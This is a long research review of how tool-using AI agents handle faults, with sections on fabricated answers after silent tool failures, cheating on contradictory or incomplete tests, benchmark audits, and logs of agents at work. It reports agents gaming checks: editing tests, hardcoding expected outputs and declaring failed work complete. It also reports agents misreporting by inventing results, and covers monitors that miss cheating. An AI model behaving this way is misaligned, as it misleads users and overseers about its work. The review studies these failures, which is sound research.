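*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined what agents tell the user after a fault. The agents worked with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The experiment used 30 tasks and nine types of fault, and each task had another route to the answer. A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one and classified it as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication. In an honest failure, the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable. In a fabrication, it stated as fact a specific result that was wrong or that the tools did not support. The table covers 2,100 runs with faults.

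| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of its failures were false answers. That is a large difference between the two agents for someone who relies on their answers.

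In one run, the agent had to total the revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half the rows, with no error message. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. It had added the returned figures correctly, but it was wrong to claim that they covered all the rows. To find the mistake, it would have needed another observation, such as a count of the rows in the table.

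Partial data of this kind was the worst fault for every agent. Overall, 38.3% of those runs ended in fabrication, and even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2%. The true effect is probably larger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the tool had returned a single row. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents were correct in only 6.6% of runs, but 78.1% ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication.

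Different faults can affect different calls, so Kaynar and colleagues also kept the call the same and changed only the tool's response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a refusal. This is good evidence that plausible content itself leads to fabrication. The effect was much larger for DeepSeek-V4 (25% after partial data and 0% after a refusal) than for the smaller Llama model (37% and 33%).

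Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. They also observe that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they retried at least three times. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of retrying, because partial data never produces a visible failure, so the runs with partial data all fall into the group with few retries.

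A tool can also return correct data for the wrong request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, so an agent that asked for London's weather might receive Manchester's. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs whose altered run had at least one working call and no rejected calls, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call correctly.

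Two of Gurram's models seemed almost immune, but this was not evidence of robustness. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. It often wrote a tool call and an invented final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. The measured increase in errors also depended on the scoring method. Gurram's figures come from a program that recomputed the correct result for each task, which put the increase at 22.0 points. Three language models that judged the same answers against short task descriptions put it at only 2.5 points. A fault experiment can therefore miss most of the damage if its judge can't tell whether the reported values are true.

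### Checking the answer with code

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch fabrications before they reached the user. In an early version, a second language model decided whether the final answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They replaced most of that judgement with code:

1. The program extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
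2. If the answer contains no value that it can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the program recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection under the first step, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

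After a rejection, the agent gets a written correction and one chance to revise, so a mistaken rejection does not necessarily ruin a correct answer. The full system also includes a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that monitors each step after an error appears and can direct the agent to change course.

| All faulted runs | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated after partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
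| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Monitor without the fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The monitor helped overall, though the step-by-step advice from a stronger model may account for much of the gain. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 points less often but was also correct 5.7 points less often.

The code checks did not help with partial data because they compare the answer only with the data the tool returned. In the revenue example, a program that recomputes the total from the retrieved rows also gets 32,000, so it accepts the answer despite the missing data. The stronger model rarely helped either, because it starts monitoring only after a visible error. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never intervened.

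Gurram's results with a simpler rule-based monitor give reason for caution about such checks. That monitor withheld the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no observation. With GPT-4o-mini, it seemed to reduce wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%, but it did so by withholding a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37.1%. Under the more reliable program-based scoring, the monitor did worse than chance. The unmonitored agent had been wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks where the monitor withheld answers, compared with about 130 expected from a random selection of the same size. One reason is that the number check treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. Kaynar and colleagues' version looked only for the main values and let the agent revise.

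### Written reasoning and reflection under faults

Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks with agents that wrote only actions, without their reasoning. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% after the agents received partial data. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer faults.

Kaynar and colleagues removed the text between a result and the next action, where an agent might remark that a table looks incomplete. Kraishan compared ordinary models, which could still write such remarks, with reasoning models, which also had private thinking. It is quite possible that an agent benefits from writing a sentence or two about each result but becomes no more alert by being a reasoning model. The scoring also differed. Kaynar and colleagues scored the final answer, while Kraishan scored what the agent said immediately after the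 fault.

Written reasoning did not help the agents find the right answer (45.6% of answers were correct with it and 45.5% without). Its main effect was to turn fabrications into honest failures, a valuable benefit of verbal review that success rates don't capture. An instruction to report missing data and never invent values had a similar but smaller effect, reducing fabrication to 13.7%. It did not reduce fabrication when the data was partial (40% with it, 38% without). An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

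*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared Reflexion with plain ReAct on simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%), and Reflexion used more additional tool calls per fault (1.8 compared with 1.2). Gupta concludes that the simpler design copes better, although Reflexion's written diagnosis of a failure might be expected to help more because the agent already knows that something went wrong.

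That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A standard test of the difference gives a z of about 1.5 (p of about 0.13), so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Even that result overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 99 faults as independent when they came from repeated runs of just 20 tasks. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old. The experiment gives no sign that reflection helps with tool faults, but it can't establish that reflection does harm.

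### Telling the agent what went wrong

If agents fail because they don't know what is wrong, a correct diagnosis should help more than extra time. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Every task remained solvable, for example by retrying, using another tool or comparing sources. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks. Most models did worse on tasks that needed more tools, and the best model's success rate fell from 57.7% on tasks needing three or fewer tools to 46.2% on those needing five or more.

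On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points higher when the tools worked normally. Tian and colleagues then let the agents retry the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of the tool problem raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, reached 52.0% with the extra rounds and 84.0% with the description.

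The agents therefore knew how to deal with most of these faults once the faults were identified. Without help, they most often responded to a first failed call by trying the same tool again (44–76% of cases, depending on the model). The designers of the fault supplied the description, so the experiment shows how much a perfect diagnosis helps, but not how an agent could obtain one.

How an error is presented to the model can matter as well as its content. A chat model's context consists of messages from a user, the model and its tools, and an error normally arrives in a tool message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) kept the error the same and varied its presentation. The study used three kinds of error: temporary ones, where the agent should repeat the call; fixable ones, where it should change an argument; and permanent ones, where it should stop and tell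 the user.

When Woo and colleagues reported a temporary error in an ordinary tool message, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. These models nearly always acted correctly on temporary and fixable errors when the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's request. Adding a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", also helped most models. But the guidance names the right action, so this part of the test measures whether a model follows advice rather than whether it can diagnose an error.

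Removing the failed call also kept Llama models from stopping after permanent errors. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message but in only 2% with the rewritten history. When Woo and colleagues kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. For most other models, the two methods worked about equally well.

Keeping failed calls in the context can also make a model more likely to repeat them. Woo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Esmail Gumaan of very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure removed most of that effect, which resembles the anchoring on failed programs that Verma found.

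Woo and colleagues then built the new-message method into the software that runs the model and tested it on complete tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with several possible tool routes, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. Its rules identified the error and gave the right advice in only 29.8% of cases. A program given the exact fault the experimenters had injected scored another 17 to 19 points higher. On Kraishan's tasks, the method made no measurable difference, perhaps because a better response to one error seldom changes the final state of a long task.

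A small test with a coding agent showed the clearest practical benefit. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. It attempted six tasks with each of two Qwen models. With the ordinary error message, it reported the problem to the user in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other. In the remaining runs, it wrote a results file whose contents it must have made up. With the new message, it made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file in all 12 runs.

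Advice to retry is risky when a call changes something, because a timeout doesn't prove that the action failed. Retrying a payment could charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting such advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

### Training on faults

Developers can also train an agent on examples of failure instead of advising it during each task. *PALADIN* (2025) trained an agent on tool errors and examples of successful recovery. Kraishan reports that recovery rose from 23.75% for untrained agents to 89.86%. The trained agent also looked up similar recovery examples while it worked, so training alone may not account for all of the gain. Another agent in the comparison was trained only on successful runs, which contained no examples of recovery.

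In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training helps a model handle faults it has not seen. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on flawed inputs, such as misspelled requests, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions, but not on runtime errors. In the test, the first tool call always returned a runtime error, such as a timeout or a server error, and the model had to make the correct call on its next turn.

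| 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Trained on flawed inputs | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Runtime errors lowered the score of the model trained on clean examples by 31.5 points and that of the model trained on flawed inputs by 23.1. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing about 27% of the gap without any practice on such errors. However, the original model lost only 23.7 points, so much of the apparent transfer comes from avoiding a weakness that training on clean examples had introduced. The gain over the original model is about four points. Another version, which learned by imitating clean examples, fell from 59.8% to about 2% after an error, so the usual kind of training data can make an agent very fragile.

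The model trained on flawed inputs was also more persistent. Zhou and colleagues counted 702 failures after runtime errors, compared with 808 for the model trained on clean examples. It gave up without making another call in about 240 cases, compared with 380, but made wrong calls in about 462, compared with 428.

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly compared training an agent with tool faults and giving it advice. They built situations where the agent had to retry, switch to another tool or recognise that the task had become impossible. Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on retail tasks and tested it on 402 others. The advice, given as notes in the context, listed alternative tools, gave rules for retrying and stopping, and estimated how often agents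 had recovered from each error.

With faults, the original model solved 20.1% of the tasks. Training alone raised this to 26.4%, the notes alone to 36.9%, and both together to 40.8%. Without faults, all four setups solved about 64%. The program updated the notes after each task according to whether the agent had succeeded, an advantage that may be hard to reproduce in practice.

The benefits depended on the type of fault:

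| Success with each fault | Original model | With notes | With notes and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Stale data | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Wrong value | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The notes helped most when an error message made clear which advice to use. They did not help with wrong values, where adding training to the notes was associated with a 10.5-point gain. In this experiment, loud faults prevented the action, while silent faults let it go through and altered only the reply, so a task could succeed even if the agent noticed nothing. The original model's higher scores on silent faults therefore don't mean that it handled them well.

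The trained behaviour transferred only weakly to other kinds of work. Without new notes, the retail-trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general tool-use benchmark, and its change on telecom tasks was within the noise. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so gains this small could reflect a lucky training run.

Neither experiment shows that training teaches an agent when to stop. Zhou and colleagues' test gives full credit for a correct second call even after an authorisation error, which a retry would rarely fix in practice. Chen and colleagues included impossible tasks in training but gave no reward for recognising them.

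## Experiments with incomplete or contradictory tests

A test suite can run without errors and still mislead an agent. Wrong programs can pass when the tests leave out part of the task, and correct programs fail when the tests require something that the task description rules out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list. The description says that for a list with an even number of items, the median is the mean of the two middle ones. The agent can see three tests:

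```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]

assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([9, 7, 8, 1, 2]) == 7
```

The code passes all three tests because each list has an odd number of items. For [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3 instead of the median, 2.5. The tests can't detect this honest mistake. Another agent might pass the same tests with a program that recognises the three lists and returns stored answers. Both agents would get the same visible score, even though the second abandoned the task to pass the tests.

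If someone adds a fourth test that wrongly expects 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], the careless draft passes it and a correct program fails. An agent that notices the conflict can either follow the description and report the faulty test, or violate the description to pass the test.

### When tests contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created conflicts between tests and problem descriptions in *ImpossibleBench*. They had a language model alter the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified problems and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. One version changed a single expected value. The other kept the original test and added a copy that expected a different result, so the tests contradicted each other as well as the description. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered tests that the official fix or the unchanged code could pass.

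Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Since no program that followed the description could pass the tests, Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems with one changed value. On the problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value. Cheating was more common on problems that were easier in their original form, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating.

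The 76% figure may include some honest misreadings. Bug reports are often vague, and an agent could read a changed value as a more exact statement of what the maintainers want. That explanation is much less plausible when the tests are contradictory.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on LiveCodeBench. With contradictory tests and a loose prompt, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of problems. The strict prompt reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, without significantly changing their scores on the original problems. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt only reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

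Zhong and colleagues had more success there when they let agents end the task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. The strict prompt had already told agents to stop, but the harness kept returning failure messages and prompting for more turns, even after an agent explained the problem. This probably led some agents to cheat. Letting agents stop reduced performance on the original problems relatively little.

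Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original problems. Making the tests read-only preserved legitimate performance and worked well for Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. Read-only access did not stop agents from writing special-case code for the tested inputs.

Later models still cheat on impossible tasks, though some do so less. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of a 2026 Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when told not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished.

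Progress has been uneven across developers. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

Agents cheat less when an honest solution is available. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small repositories that each contained a proper solution and a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. In ImpossibleBench, the only honest outcome was to fail the tests, so its rates measure how agents respond to a conflict, not how often they cheat in ordinary work.

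### Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones

Incomplete tests are probably a more common problem than contradictory ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied their effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a data format parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features, as the task description said real users would. The paper measured the effect as the gap between the two pass rates, visible minus hidden.

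Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Large gaps were more common on larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the relationship was weak (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but their case studies show that most of it came from ordinary failures. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this failure was not deliberate.

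Deliberate exploits were rare but could be extreme. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded that compiler because its visible score was lower.

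Withholding the test from agents does not necessarily improve their work. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents without access to the scoring test built too little of the library the user requested. Agents with access passed the test using a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing.

### More rounds against the same tests

Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap at each step of the search. It never disappeared, and with two of the three search methods it widened late in the run. With the third method, which kept the best version so far, the typical gap changed less. A program can improve even as the gap widens, for example if its visible score rises by 20 points and its hidden score by 10.

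In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a model revised 220 repairs that had failed model-written tests, working against those same tests. Only 22 of the revised repairs passed those tests, and 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests, so revision produced at most eight correct repairs.

Once a program passes every visible test, there are no test failures to guide further revision. In one setting in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first drafts passed the visible tests, so the loop made no revisions, even though five of the drafts failed the hidden tests.

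Agents can write more tests themselves, but these tend to resemble the ones they already have. *OWE-Bench* (2026) found a gap of 20.4 points between development and hidden scores on some of its long engineering tasks. The gap was about the same whether or not programs included checks, and telling agents to validate their work did not help. This fits the earlier finding that failed repairs often passed the agents' own tests.

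Revising code against imperfect tests can still improve the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that all three models tested improved by revising code against tests they had generated, with most of the gains in the early and middle rounds. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised both the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench problems, from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory versions, from 33% to 38%.

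### Audits of the benchmarks

Hidden tests can be incomplete too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the official fix. These files may not cover everything that a different repair affects.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First, a model wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. Then it wrote plausible but wrong repairs and added tests to reject any that still passed. In one problem, the original tests used only text passwords, so 25 repairs passed even though they failed on passwords of other types.

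The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously accepted repairs from the 30 leading agents. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Yu and colleagues found that new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict because they were tied to details of the official fix, and corrected them before counting rejections. Leaving those tasks out reduces the number of rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%, so the main finding does not depend on the corrections. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks, not the share of valid repairs that the tests wrongly reject. Judging the 19.8% figure would require the second rate.

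*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure, 26.8%, after a model wrote new tests aimed at each accepted repair. A test counted if the agent's repair failed it and the official fix passed. Such a test shows that the two behave differently, usually but not always because the agent's repair is wrong.

Other audits found tests that reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, but the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of that total.

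The models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce details of some problems or official fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. After a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if the estimate is right, the broken tasks they passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

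These audits cast more doubt on absolute scores than on comparisons between two versions of the same agent, because the same faulty tests score both versions. But a difference of one or two points on SWE-bench could still come from how each version happens to handle the flawed tasks.

### Remedies and their costs

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests fairly cheaply, spending $4.98 for each task whose tests they improved. However, their method requires the official fix, so it can repair a benchmark but can't help an agent with a new bug.

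Showing the agent more demanding tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Better tests reveal what is missing, which helps only if the agent can build it.

Hiding tests protects the final score but deprives the agent of useful information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 solved 4 to 5 percentage points more of the requests when they could see the tests from earlier requests. Those tests helped the models preserve existing behaviour and also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on.

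A proof checker can establish that a program meets a formal specification for every input, including those the tests miss. *SWE-Proof* found that a structured specification in ordinary language did not give the same protection. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a model writes a formal specification from the task description before the agent starts work, without seeing the tests, and a proof checker looks for a contradiction between the specification and the tests. The proof is only as good as the model's reading of the description, but it could warn developers about an impossible task before an agent has a chance to cheat on it.

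Independent review can catch problems that no test covers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written repairs without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for such review, since agents in *GameSWE* (2026) submitted their work as complete in 70% of failed attempts.

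That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had merged. Some of their objections concerned style, and the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human developer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result is good evidence that passing tests is a lower standard than acceptance by a maintainer, but it doesn't mean that half of the repairs failed to fix the bug.

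Using a language model to review agents' work takes less human time, but the model misses more cheating on large projects. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in records of successful attempts at impossible tasks. The models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, an agent had to stop a database tool from using outdated option names. It instead wrote code that preferred those names, as the altered test required, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

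## Records of agents at work

Records of agents at work include the agents' trajectories, surveys of the people who build them, and company accounts of projects that went unusually well or badly. These records show that a behaviour happens outside experiments, and often how it unfolded. They don't isolate the effect of feedback, because nobody ran the same agent on the same job without it. They also overrepresent unusual outcomes, because people are more likely to report a lost folder than a routine file move.

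Records are most useful for finding the step where an agent's use of feedback failed. The agent has to observe a result, interpret it correctly, revise its work accordingly, and stop at the right time.

### Reasoning in place of acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that reason about what a command would return instead of running it. They collected about 4,000 trajectories from 19 models working on SWE-bench Verified and described three patterns:

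- Analysis paralysis: the agent keeps extending its plan and carries out little of it.
- Rogue actions: after an error, the agent writes several dependent actions at once, without waiting for the result of the first.
- Premature disengagement: the agent ends the task because it has predicted the outcome, without checking it.

The first two are failures to observe, and the third is a failure to stop at the right time.

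Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 for how far the agent preferred its own reasoning to the environment, without being shown whether the repair had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and ordinary models 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the paper describes the difference as nearly threefold. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. But smaller models also tended to score higher, so low ability could explain both the high scores and the failures. Part of the correlation may also come from how the score is defined, because giving up raises it and an agent that gives up has usually failed.

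Comparing runs of one model on the same problems is more informative. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 several times with low reasoning effort and kept the run with the lowest score.

| o1 setup | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scored of two runs, low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scored of three runs, low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
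| One run, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The score therefore gives some indication of which of two attempts is better, even when the model is the same. The paper's headline result, a gain of almost 30% with 43% lower costs, uses two different baselines. The gain is relative to a single low-effort run, which costs half as much, and the saving is relative to a high-effort run, which solved slightly more.

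o1 had a slightly higher score with low effort (2.77) than with high effort (2.43), so long reasoning wasn't the problem in itself. Letting o1 use its native format for tool calls made a bigger difference, raising its success rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and cutting its score to 1.05. The model may act more readily in a format it has trained on, or more of its calls may just have worked.

These models are old now, and the later agents whose trajectories Lin and colleagues counted tested their work often. Analysis paralysis is probably less common than it was, though we can't tell from a count of test runs whether the agents used the results well.

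### What builders report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed systems. It concludes that practitioners get reliability from the design of the whole system, not from advances in algorithms. This fits the experiments in which a stopping rule or a better test did more than another round of reflection. However, the respondents could only report what they believed had worked, and a team that adds tests, permission limits and human review together cannot tell which helped. Teams whose agents never became reliable enough to deploy are also likely to be under-represented.

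Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide based on work with security teams, reports that the bottleneck is now verifying, ranking and fixing reported flaws, since many agents can search a codebase in parallel. A model can produce plausible reports by reading code, but someone still has to establish which of the reported flaws are real.

Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. Even with this many sessions, comparing them would not by itself show how much running tests helps. If sessions with more test runs succeeded more often, the tests might explain little of the difference, because projects with good tests also tend to have clearer code and more experienced owners.

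### Longer tasks

METR tracks how long a task agents can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. Such a curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time, β is how sharply success falls on longer tasks, and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

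In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The exact task lengths are uncertain. When METR (2026) revised an earlier set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. Even an error of that size would leave a very large increase since early 2025.

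METR's agents use tools throughout, and each new point on the trend is a new model, so the trend can't isolate the effect of feedback. If steps succeed or fail independently and their number grows in proportion to the length of the task, a horizon 27 times longer requires about one twenty-seventh as many uncorrected errors per step. Models could produce the same curve by making fewer mistakes, by catching and repairing more of them, or both.

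Progress seems to be weaker where results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. But developers can use a reliable check to reward a model during training, and an agent can consult one during a task. Epoch AI points to the use in training, which could produce the same pattern even if agents never read a test result during a task.

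### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers had written it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and it leaked memory and crashed. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once and one engineer supervising. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, and is therefore describing an employer's product, but writes openly about what went wrong.

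Sumner and Claude began by spending about three hours discussing how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 files and were told not to compile anything. Two other agents reviewed each change, which then went through a round of fixes. Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet" at the end of this stage.

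Execution then supplied the feedback in stages:

1. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors once agents had untangled circular dependencies in the code. A script saved the errors by file, and agents divided them up and fixed them.
2. Agents got the program to start, then got each of its commands to run, working from a saved record of each crash.
3. Agents ran Bun's existing test suite, first on about 100 files at a time and then in full on six platforms. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

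The test suite was an exceptionally strong check. On one Linux platform it ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions. Bun's developers had written it to test the old program, so it was not designed to confirm the agents' work, and because it was in TypeScript it could test the Rust version unchanged. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, and merged the new code only after every test had passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

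Because execution came so late, this record allows a rough before-and-after comparison. A capable model had planned the translation, written it and had it reviewed twice, and the program still didn't compile. Two rounds of reading were far from enough for a job of this size, though the record doesn't show how well the agents would have done if they had known they would never have a compiler.

The reviews were still useful. Each reviewer saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and was told to find out why it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a block of memory while another library was still using it, which would have led to a second attempt to free the same block. Sumner doesn't report how often reviewers objected to correct code, or how many of the bugs they found the tests would have caught anyway, so we can't put their detection and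 false alarm rates into the review formula.

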